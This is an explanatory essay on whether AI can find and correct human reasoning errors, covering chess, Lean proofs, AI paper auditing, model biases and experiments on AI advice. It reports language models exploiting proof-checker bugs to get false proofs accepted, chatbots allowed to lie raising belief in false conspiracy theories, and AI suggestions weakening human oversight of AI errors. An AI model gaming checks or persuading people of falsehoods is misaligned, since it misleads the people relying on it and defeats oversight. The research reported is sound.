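The more information and reasoning ability we add, the less the adviser resembles the person she is advising. Suppose a woman loves the songs of her village. A version of her who had heard all the music in the world might find them dull and want her to take up something else. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that someone who had absorbed so much would have a different personality, and that the actual person may have no reason to treat the adviser's opinions as authoritative. David Sobel raised a related problem in 1994, which is that the adviser would need to know what two ways of life are like from the inside to compare them, but part of living in a closed religious community is never having known anything else.

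Railton's version of the theory helps a little, because the adviser has to consider the woman's actual tastes. The adviser can see that the songs make the woman happy and tell her to keep singing. But nothing guarantees the adviser would be sympathetic. She might regard the woman's life much as a healthy person regards a severe brain injury, and wish for something the woman would find horrifying.

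A more cautious reply is to idealize people no further than necessary. To judge whether the woman who took $14 instead of a ticket from the bag made a mistake, a corrector only needs to imagine her with the correct ticket count and a few quiet minutes to think. This imagined woman is hardly a stranger to the real one (the distance between them is short, in Yudkowsky's terms), and the real woman could check the result by counting the tickets herself. The objection is much stronger when an AI claims to know what she would value after a thousand years of thought.

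### Which reasoning counts as better?

The definition of idealized judgement includes "better reasoning", so it presupposes the standard of reasoning that the corrector was looking for. Whoever specifies the idealization therefore settles the dispute in advance. If better reasoning includes obeying the independence axiom, an idealized Allais would switch to C by definition, and his agreement would prove nothing. If it doesn't include the axiom, he may keep his original choices.

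One way to avoid this problem is to describe the better conditions without mentioning any disputed rule. The person is rested, has plenty of time, knows the relevant facts and makes no arithmetic mistakes. These conditions are enough to resolve cases like Lonnie's milk or a miscounted bag of tickets. However, people can meet all of them and still disagree, as Savage and Allais did for decades.

Yudkowsky's answer was that people's own wishes should determine how the extrapolation works. The gambler who thinks that black is due might want to reason more like a statistician, and then his idealized self would give up the belief. But a gambler who believes that fate balances good luck with bad might want to get better at reading the signs, and then his idealized self would share the mistake and defend it more skilfully.

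A better reply is that nobody has to specify the whole of good reasoning at once. Savage and Allais agreed about arithmetic, what each ticket paid and most of logic. A corrector can use what both sides accept to rule out confusions, and then see whether they still disagree. Little disagreement would remain about dominance, but some people would probably still disagree about independence, and the corrector would have no neutral way to choose between the two sides.

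## How well AI finds errors when answers can be checked

Savage and Allais could keep disagreeing because nothing outside their arguments could show which of them was right. In chess endgames and mathematical proofs, by contrast, a computer can establish whether a move throws away a win or whether a step follows from earlier ones, without relying on anyone's opinion. We can therefore measure how well AI finds human mistakes in these fields and how often it makes its own.

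### What predicts a chess blunder

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied chess positions with at most six pieces. Computers have solved all of these by working backwards from finished games, so we know whether each position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw with perfect play on both sides. They defined a blunder as a move that worsens this result for the player, for example by turning a win into a draw.

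Ordinary chess programs couldn't have supplied this standard, even though they beat every human, because they may rank one move above another when both lead to the same result. A player who chooses the lower-ranked move hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

The data included 24.6 million moves from amateur games on an internet server and 880,000 from tournament games between the world's strongest players. The researchers measured the danger of each position by its blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders. A simple model fits the results quite well. It assumes that a player is c times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder, so with b blunders and s sound moves available,

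P(blunder) = b / (c × s + b)

The best value of c was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. For positions with ten legal moves, the model gives these chances of a blunder:

| Blunders among ten legal moves | Amateurs | Top players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 6% | 1% |
| 9 | 38% | 8% |

The position can matter more than the player's skill. In the actual games, players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than weak amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3.

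Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict individual blunders in amateur games, using a sample in which half the moves were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions based on the player's remaining time were right 53% of the time, and predictions based on both players' ratings were right 55% of the time. Features of the position alone gave 75%, and adding ratings and time did not improve on that. Ratings did help when the researchers compared players facing exactly the same position, where ratings alone predicted 62% of the outcomes.

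Visitors from chess forums, 720 in all, saw pairs of positions and guessed in which one White had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the program. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) later trained a neural network on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves to make similar predictions. Such predictions could help warn players about difficult positions.

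In several common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. The player had a forced win in each one, so had nothing to gain by giving it up. Stanovich and West had treated it as a clue that an answer was correct if abler people were more likely to give it. In these positions, that clue would have suggested that the blunder was correct.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

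An AI that can find a mistake may not be able to teach people how to avoid it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract new chess ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to some of the world's best players. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human.

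AlphaZero's neural network converts each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it had considered and rejected. They looked for a set of weights v that gave the chosen line a score at least as high at every step:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of numbers for the position at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the list for the rejected line. Among the weights that met this condition, they took those with the smallest total size, which favours solutions that use few of the numbers. They called each solution a concept, and nobody had to name it or know in advance what it meant.

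Many of these concepts were useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters:

- Teachability. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- Novelty. They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce the concept more accurately than patterns from top human games. This removed another 27.1% of those that remained.

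The students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, whom Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, thank by name. Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The scores are anonymous:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
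|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, which made a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever.

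The grandmasters' performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The study had no control group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts. The second set of puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for moves that seem strange. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this last possibility and call the study a proof of concept.

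A solution also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. No computer has solved these positions, so the standard was a stronger player's choice. That choice is probably very good, but a move that is best for AlphaZero may be too hard for a human to follow up. In their notes on the second set of puzzles, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another.

Some of what makes a chess program strong may be hard to put in human terms. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to 50–65%.

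### How a proof checker works

A mathematician doesn't have to trust a stronger reasoner's opinion if the reasoner supplies a proof that a computer can check. Lean is the most popular program for this. Users write the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms by the rules of logic.

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. If a and b are even, then a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n, so

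a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n)

which is even. In Lean, the proof must include the definition of "even" and the algebraic rule that justifies taking out the 2. If someone wrote 2mn in place of 2(m + n), Lean would reject the step, whether the author was a professor or a language model. This helps with what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a trust bottleneck. Mathematicians can't personally verify every result they use, so they tend to rely on people and journals they know.

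Lean exposes mistakes in a paper without searching for them, because a proof can't be completed in Lean while a step is missing. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes a paper that claimed to prove that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer didn't know where the error was but advised the author to rewrite the argument in Lean. Lean verified large parts of the argument but not one particular step, so it could confirm only that the theorem holds if that step is correct.

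Proof checkers also let mathematicians accept results that AI found before any human did. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, along with versions for the proof checker Lean. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes them. The proofs settle a problem that had been open since the late 1970s, showing that one well-known calculation on a table of numbers is far harder than a very similar one.

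The following day, OpenAI released an AI proof that multiplying two very large n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer. As Andreas Maier noted in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. AI solved a problem that experts had not solved and showed that many of them had expected the wrong answer.

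These proofs show that AI can outreason the best humans on some precisely stated problems, but not that a typical AI argument is sound, because a system that produces a thousand attempts and keeps the one that passes the checker can succeed even if the other 999 are wrong. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) warns that proofs from language models often contain subtle errors, and argues that mathematicians who publish such proofs should also supply a computer-checkable version.

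Even then, the formal theorem may not be the one the author had in mind. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of open problems written in Lean, classifies the ways this happens. For example, subtracting natural numbers in Lean never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this may prove a different statement from the one they intended. By October 2026 the collection contained 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections of this general kind. More rarely, language models have found bugs in proof checkers and used them to get false proofs accepted.

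### Errors in published papers

For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers from a top mathematics journal into Lean by hand, and reviewed every translation. They then asked AI models to look for mistakes.

| What the AI audit found | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing mathematically significant | 32 |
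| A missing assumption that made the published theorem false as stated | 7 |
| A mistake in the researchers' own translation | 11 |

Almost all the slips in the published theorems were trivial. For example, one theorem states that a positive quantity is no larger than an expression multiplied by log ℓ, which is false when ℓ = 1 because log ℓ is then 0. The theorem should have included the condition that ℓ is at least 2. Experts would probably have supplied this condition without thinking, and its omission did not affect the main result. The 11 mistakes in the translations are more striking, because people with experience in Lean had already checked the translations carefully.

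*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool for translating papers into Lean and reports that most of the gaps translation exposes don't affect a paper's main conclusions. The tool involves the author because the right reading of an ambiguous statement depends on what the author meant. Similarly, in the Linda problem, a corrector needs to know how the student understood "probable".

Checking a proof by computer occasionally reveals a serious error. Machine Herald's *Lean Theorem Prover Catches First Non-Trivial Error in a Physics Paper* (2026) reports that Joseph Tooby-Smith of the University of Bath translated a widely cited 2006 particle physics paper into Lean and found that its central theorem about stability was false.

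Few papers have a formal version, so most AI checkers read the ordinary text. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 published papers about AI. It looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, and flagged an average of 4.7 possible mistakes per paper. The researchers examined 316 of these flags by hand and confirmed 263 (83%). They judged 86 of the confirmed mistakes to be potentially substantive. For instance, one paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million.

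That check couldn't show what the AI had missed, so the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers. The AI found 60% of the mistakes. Mistakes that undermine a paper's main claims seem to be harder to find. In *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 identified 39.1% of planted errors of this kind, even with ten guesses per paper.

Newer systems do better, though the results vary widely. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The table shows the share of errors in the astrophysics papers that some of the systems found when given detailed instructions. Claude Code uses the same model as the system in the row above it, but can also run programs and fetch other papers. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines several models and always retrieves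 the cited papers.

| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | Other errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 58% | 45% | 36% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% |
| Claude Code | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |

Being able to run programs helped Claude find errors in numbers and mathematics, and looking up the cited papers raised the share of citation errors found to more than twice that of most other systems. GPT-5.5 did best on the machine-learning papers, finding 81% of all errors. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since these tests.

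Planted errors may differ from real ones, because changing a number is easier than recreating a mistake that an author would overlook for months. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a test with 100 planted errors, found that every system struggled when the error was something missing from the paper.

### Counting the false alarms

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the systems on clean copies of the papers, and for most systems fewer than 10% of the flags were false. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable, and automated checks rejected 30% of them in the astrophysics papers and 67% in the machine-learning papers. The checks can also be wrong, so the figures are less reliable than those from the human review of GPT-5's flags.

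The share of false alarms also depends on how many errors there are to find, for the same reason that the answer to the taxicab problem depends on the share of blue cabs. Suppose a checker flags 80% of wrong steps and 5% of sound ones:

| Wrong steps in a 100-step proof | Real errors flagged | Sound steps flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 4.5 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 4.95 | 14% |

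The same checker could therefore be helpful to a student and exasperating to a careful expert.

Some apparent false alarms are real errors that nobody had noticed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested a checker on papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake. The test counted any mistake the authors hadn't mentioned as a false alarm, even if it was real, so the true false-alarm rate can be no higher than the measured one.

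An AI judge can also flag a correct proof because it misunderstands the task. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29 errors in AI-written proofs of theorems from Euclid, and two experts confirmed 26 of them. In the other three, the judge had compared the proof with a longer one in a standard edition and flagged it for leaving out a case. The theorem as stated didn't require that case, so the proof was correct. The judge had applied the standard for a slightly different problem, as psychologists have often done when assessing their participants.

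### Biases in the corrector

Language models learn from human writing and may pick up human errors from it. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, gave 45 models questions designed to reveal eight well-known biases. On average, the models gave the biased answer 17.8% to 57.3% of the time. Larger models tended to do better. Adding detail to the question reduced most of the biases but strengthened one, the tendency to explain behaviour by someone's character instead of their situation.

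These models are now old, and some of the questions share the weaknesses of the human experiments. One question offers a model either 100 coins for certain or a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The researchers count choosing the certain 100 as biased because the gamble is worth 150 on average. But disliking risk isn't an error in itself, as the woman who took $14 instead of a ticket showed.

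In a worse example, one of two people is a therapist and the other is an electrician. One wears overalls and boots, and the other wears a shirt and dress trousers. The researchers call it biased to guess that the second person is the therapist, because they say each is equally likely to be. That ignores the clothes, which are evidence. If electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, Bayes' rule supports the guess. A model trained to avoid this "bias" would reason less well.

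*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a cleaner method for some biases, giving three models the same question with and without something that shouldn't affect the answer. When the models compared two options, the order of the options changed their choice in 30% to 66% of cases. On opinion questions, the models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with about 37% expected by chance.

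Telling the models to avoid bias greatly reduced their preference for the first option. On judgement tasks, however, accuracy was 4.4% lower when the prompt warned against the bias than when the prompt encouraged it. An answer counted as accurate if it matched the model's answer without the biasing detail, so overcorrecting would also lower the score. People who ask an AI to "be unbiased" may therefore get answers that are distorted in a different way.

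Huang and colleagues also identified a pattern in the models' internal activity associated with each type of bias and subtracted it while the models were working. This reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%, but one model lost up to 19 percentage points on tests of its other abilities.

Current models are well ahead of all three in that study. They make far fewer simple mistakes, but still make them inconsistently. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer correctly every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of each question. Most of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

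Models also differ in how often they guess when they can't answer a question correctly. In tests that the firm Artificial Analysis published in October and November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of such questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 50%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 4%. Someone reading a confident criticism from one of these models needs to know how often that model guesses.

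### If a model keeps giving the same answer

A common way to catch a model's mistakes is to ask the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. This works well if the wrong answers vary. If a model solves a puzzle 40% of the time and its other answers are all different, the right answer will easily be the most frequent. But if it solves the puzzle 30% of the time, and 50% of the time misreads the puzzle and gives the same wrong answer, a single answer has a 30% chance of being right, while the most frequent of 100 answers will almost certainly be wrong.

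Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often a model's wrong answers coincide. If a model gives n wrong answers to a problem, and n_a of them are the particular answer a, the chance that two wrong answers picked at random will match is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For example, if a model gives six wrong answers, four of them "12" and two "15", then C = (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) ≈ 0.47. If all six were different, C would be 0.

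Althoubi tested two sizes of a model on five sets of problems, with and without having the model write out its reasoning before answering. Reasoning made the wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons. On 500 mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers matched rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model. Reasoning also made the models right more often, so there were fewer problems on which a vote could go wrong, and voting still improved accuracy overall.

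Agreement is therefore evidence that an answer is right, but it can be very weak evidence. Althoubi cites another 2026 study, by Ding, in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the difficult science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. The students who collected those answers didn't record the exact version of the model, so the figure is rough. Part of the agreement arose because the model favored certain positions in the list of options. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%.

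Running the calculation as a program, opening the cited paper or writing the disputed step in Lean is more informative than repeating the question, because these checks could fail for different reasons than the model does. Repeating the question can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. Where none of these checks is possible, it helps to shuffle the options or reword the question, because a model that changes its answer when only the order changes can't have had a good reason for its original answer.

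## Whether AI correction makes people reason better

Pointing out someone's mistake may not help them, and if it does, it can help in different ways. Suppose a chatbot tells the gambler who thinks black is due that each roulette spin is independent, and advises him not to bet. He might decline the next bet because of that advice, which is a better answer with AI present. He might still believe a month later that each spin is independent, which is a truer belief afterwards. Or he might realize, without a chatbot's help, that he makes the same mistake when he picks lottery numbers that haven't come up lately, which is better unaided reasoning on new problems. Most experiments measure only one of these outcomes, and success at one doesn't imply success at another.

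### Better answers with AI present

*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a company that applies behavioural science to public policy. The team asked 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States questions designed to reveal well-known biases. One group had no AI, a second could consult a chatbot if they wished, and a third had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering. A fourth had to do the same with a chatbot instructed to ask questions that encouraged reflection instead of giving answers.

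Four of the questions tested familiar biases:

- Decoy effect. People chose between a $59 online magazine subscription and a $125 one that included the print edition too. Half of them also saw a decoy, the print edition alone for $125.
- Sunk costs. They had booked a hotel room for a club meeting when a library offered a better room for free. They had paid the hotel either $300 or a $30 deposit, and could get neither back.
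- Outcome bias. A taxi driver took the route that makes 11% of drivers late instead of the one that makes 15% late. The passenger either caught or missed a flight, and people said which route they would take next time.
- Anchoring. People estimated how many babies are born each day in the United States, after saying whether the number was above or below a figure they knew to be random. The figure was 100 for some and 50,000 for others.

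| Size of the effect | No AI | AI that gives advice | AI that asks questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy: fall in share choosing the $59 option | 10 points | 30 points | 17 points |
| Sunk costs: rise in share keeping the hotel | 29 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Outcome bias: rise in share choosing the worse route | 32 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Anchoring: shift in the median estimate | 24,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

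The chatbot that gave advice reduced three of the four effects. The one that asked questions made no statistically reliable difference to any of them.

The advice made the decoy effect worse. When people saw only two subscriptions, the chatbot could warn them that the expensive one was there to make the other look cheap, which BIT considers a misuse of the idea of anchoring. When the decoy was present, the chatbot could correctly explain that it pushes people towards the $125 bundle, but still recommend the bundle as the most logical choice.

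The improvements are also less impressive than they look. The chatbot was free to tell people roughly how many babies are born each day, so the anchoring result may show only that people don't need to guess a number they can look up. The sunk-cost question is also flawed, because people who had paid the $30 deposit still owed the hotel $270, while people who had paid $300 owed nothing more. Someone with a mild preference for the hotel could sensibly keep it if it was fully paid for but give it up if they still owed $270, so part of the 29-point gap may reflect good reasoning.

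People were also more likely to drop out if they had to use a chatbot. Of those who started, 94% of the group without AI finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the chatbot that gave advice and 65% of those who had to consult the one that asked questions. BIT calculated that some of the results could shrink substantially or reverse under the worst assumptions about the people who dropped out.

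All participants then solved two new problems without the chatbot, one involving a decoy among gym memberships and the other a sunk cost for a cinema ticket. The groups did not differ significantly on either. A few minutes of good advice about a meeting room apparently didn't teach people to ignore sunk costs, and it did no detectable harm.

### What counted as a mistake in the trolley problem

BIT's fifth question had no agreed answer. In one version, Denise can switch a runaway train to a side track, killing one person to save five. In the other, Frank can save five people only by shoving a large man in front of the train. Without AI, about 85% of participants said switching the train was morally acceptable, and about 14% said the same of shoving the man.

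The chatbot that asked questions narrowed this gap from 71 percentage points to about 56. BIT suggests that it led people to notice the similarities between the two cases and so decide more consistently. The standard here is coherence between two judgements, but treating the cases differently is incoherent only if they are alike in every way that matters. BIT points out that in Kantian ethics they differ, because Frank would be using the man as a means to save the others.

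BIT's figures also suggest that the gap narrowed mainly because more people approved of shoving the man. If fewer people had approved of switching the train, the measure would have counted that as the same improvement. A utilitarian would welcome the first change, while a Kantian might prefer the second. BIT labelled approval "the utilitarian option" but didn't say it was right. The result therefore shows that a chatbot can influence moral judgements, but not that it corrected any.

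### When the advice is wrong

Following an AI's advice is usually sensible if the AI is usually right, so it is hard to tell whether people follow it out of trust or laziness. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) therefore chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. They asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and always let them decline to answer.

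In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. Paying for accuracy helped only a little. In one version, a right answer earned $0.10, a wrong one cost $0.10 and "I don't know" cost nothing:

| With money at stake | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Said "I don't know" | 21% | 2% |
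| Answered correctly | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 38 | 74 |

With these payments, someone whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect to gain

0.10 × p − 0.10 × (1 − p) = 0.20p − 0.10

dollars by answering, which is positive only if p is above 50%. People who were 74% confident were therefore right to answer, given that confidence. Their mistake was to be so confident. Those without AI had a fairly accurate idea of how much they knew, while those with it were more than four times as confident as their results justified.

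It isn't clear that every participant reasoned badly. Someone who has often got good answers from chatbots has some reason to trust the next answer, and the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. Marcoccia and colleagues found that stronger models often answered these questions correctly. The experiments show that an AI's wrong answer can make people less aware of their own ignorance, but they don't show how often AI misleads people. The loss of awareness was just as large when the advice appeared automatically as when people asked for it.

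People also become worse at catching an AI's mistakes when an AI helps them look. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The tasks included checking facts, spotting deception and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Three people judged each question, and the most common answer counted as the group's. In one form of assistance, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, each with a short justification.

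On questions that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, groups without help were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for groups that saw its suggestions. On questions that Sonnet got right, the suggestions helped. For every 1,000 questions, the results work out as follows:

| Questions the group got right | Without help | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Of the 653 that Sonnet got right | 498 | 546 |
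| Of the 347 that Sonnet got wrong | 127 | 71 |
| Total | 625 | 617 |

The total hardly changed, but people's answers became less useful as a check on the AI. A different method, in which Google's Gemini divided each question into parts and filled in most of them, raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but lowered accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8% in cases where Gemini was wrong.

Offering alternatives didn't solve the problem. On one set of questions about deception, Sonnet's top answer was sometimes wrong while another of its suggestions was right. In these cases, only 11% of the people who chose one of the suggestions chose the right one. Picking a suggestion at random would have been right at least a third of the time, so the wrong answers must have been more attractive than the right one, perhaps because Sonnet and the human judges tend to make some of the same mistakes.

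Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so differences between the people in each condition may explain some of the change. If the pattern holds, people can give an independent check if they answer before seeing the AI's answer. Someone would still have to decide which answer to use when the two disagree. Always choosing correctly between Sonnet and unassisted people would have raised accuracy to 78%, but the automatic methods Shi and colleagues tried were on average no better than relying on whichever source was more accurate overall.

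### Truer beliefs after a conversation

The best evidence that AI can change beliefs for the better comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes in total. A control group talked to it about something else.

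In the first study, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. After the conversation, 27% of the believers rated their theory as more likely false than true, compared with 2% of the control group. Two months later, belief had not rebounded significantly. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

*Science* has since issued an expression of concern about the paper. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the researchers had found inconsistencies in their dataset but said a reanalysis upheld their findings. Their corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (September 2026), reduces the main sample from 2,190 people to 2,044. It still reports a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted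 two months, so the main result stands, though the first study's exact figures may be slightly off.

Later studies have found effects in the same direction. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. Conversations with an AI reduced their confidence in those claims more than a plain statement that the claims were wrong did. Arguments tailored to their values worked no better than arguments focused on the facts.

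Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. In both groups, belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in other poorly supported claims by about 5. This suggests that the arguments matter more than who seems to be making them. However, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that an AI is less persuasive if people think it is politically biased, so reputation still matters.

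People can accept a better-supported conclusion without learning to weigh evidence. None of these studies tested whether believers argued differently after the conversation than before. Boissin and colleagues analysed what participants wrote during the conversation. Those who thought they were talking to an AI used a slightly narrower vocabulary than the other participants, but the two groups did not differ reliably in how they connected their arguments or expressed uncertainty. This comparison is between groups given different descriptions of the speaker, so it can't show whether the conversation changed how anyone argues.

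In the 2024 study, belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell, by about three points on average. Participants may have learned to question weak evidence, or they may simply have formed a lower opinion of conspiracy theories in general.

### The same method can spread falsehoods

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. Unless otherwise stated, the chatbots had permission to lie.

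| Chatbot | Average rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Average fall when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

About nine in ten of these theories were false, yet most of the chatbots could raise belief in them about as well as they could lower it. If a woman goes from 50% to 64% sure of a theory after talking to the first of these chatbots, her change of mind reflects the chatbot's instructions and is almost no evidence of whether the theory is true.

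People couldn't rely on their impression of the conversation either. In the first experiment, they rated the chatbot that promoted the conspiracy theory as more informative, more collaborative and better at arguing than the one that criticized it. Belief in other conspiracy theories also rose when the chatbot had argued for one theory and fell when it had argued against one. The similar effect in the 2024 study is therefore weak evidence that anyone had learned to reason better.

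Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but left it about as effective at criticizing them. This was partly because it sometimes began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend. GPT-5.2, a later model, did this in most conversations without being told to stick to the truth, so belief fell by 14 points even when the model was told to raise it.

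Accuracy didn't remove the danger completely. Belief still rose when the chatbot argued for the theory using only true statements, because a selection of true statements can mislead. For example, a chatbot arguing that airliners spray chemicals to control the public could truthfully say that governments have experimented with cloud seeding but omit that the white trails behind aircraft are mostly ice. Fact-checking each statement separately wouldn't catch the omission.

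Some evidence suggests that truth has an advantage. In the first experiment, belief changed by 40 points or more for 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory and 7% of those who heard arguments in favour. In another experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory. Arguments against it made them much less willing to share posts that supported it, while arguments in favour had little effect on what they would share. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

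### Reasoning after the AI has gone

The most direct way to test whether AI has improved someone's reasoning is to give them a new problem to solve without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this with mathematics students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students at a large school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute sessions. Some practised with textbooks and notes, some with a program much like ordinary ChatGPT, and some with a tutoring version that gave hints without revealing the answer.

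KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results, compared with students who practised without AI:

| | Practice problems solved, with AI | Later test, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% worse |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% more | No difference |

Judged only by the practice problems, both programs looked excellent. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The other program's hints prevented the harm to learning, but students who used it did no better on the test than those who worked alone.

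A shorter experience can have a similar effect on adults. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first, some participants could use GPT-5 on 12 fraction problems. It already had the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the result. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

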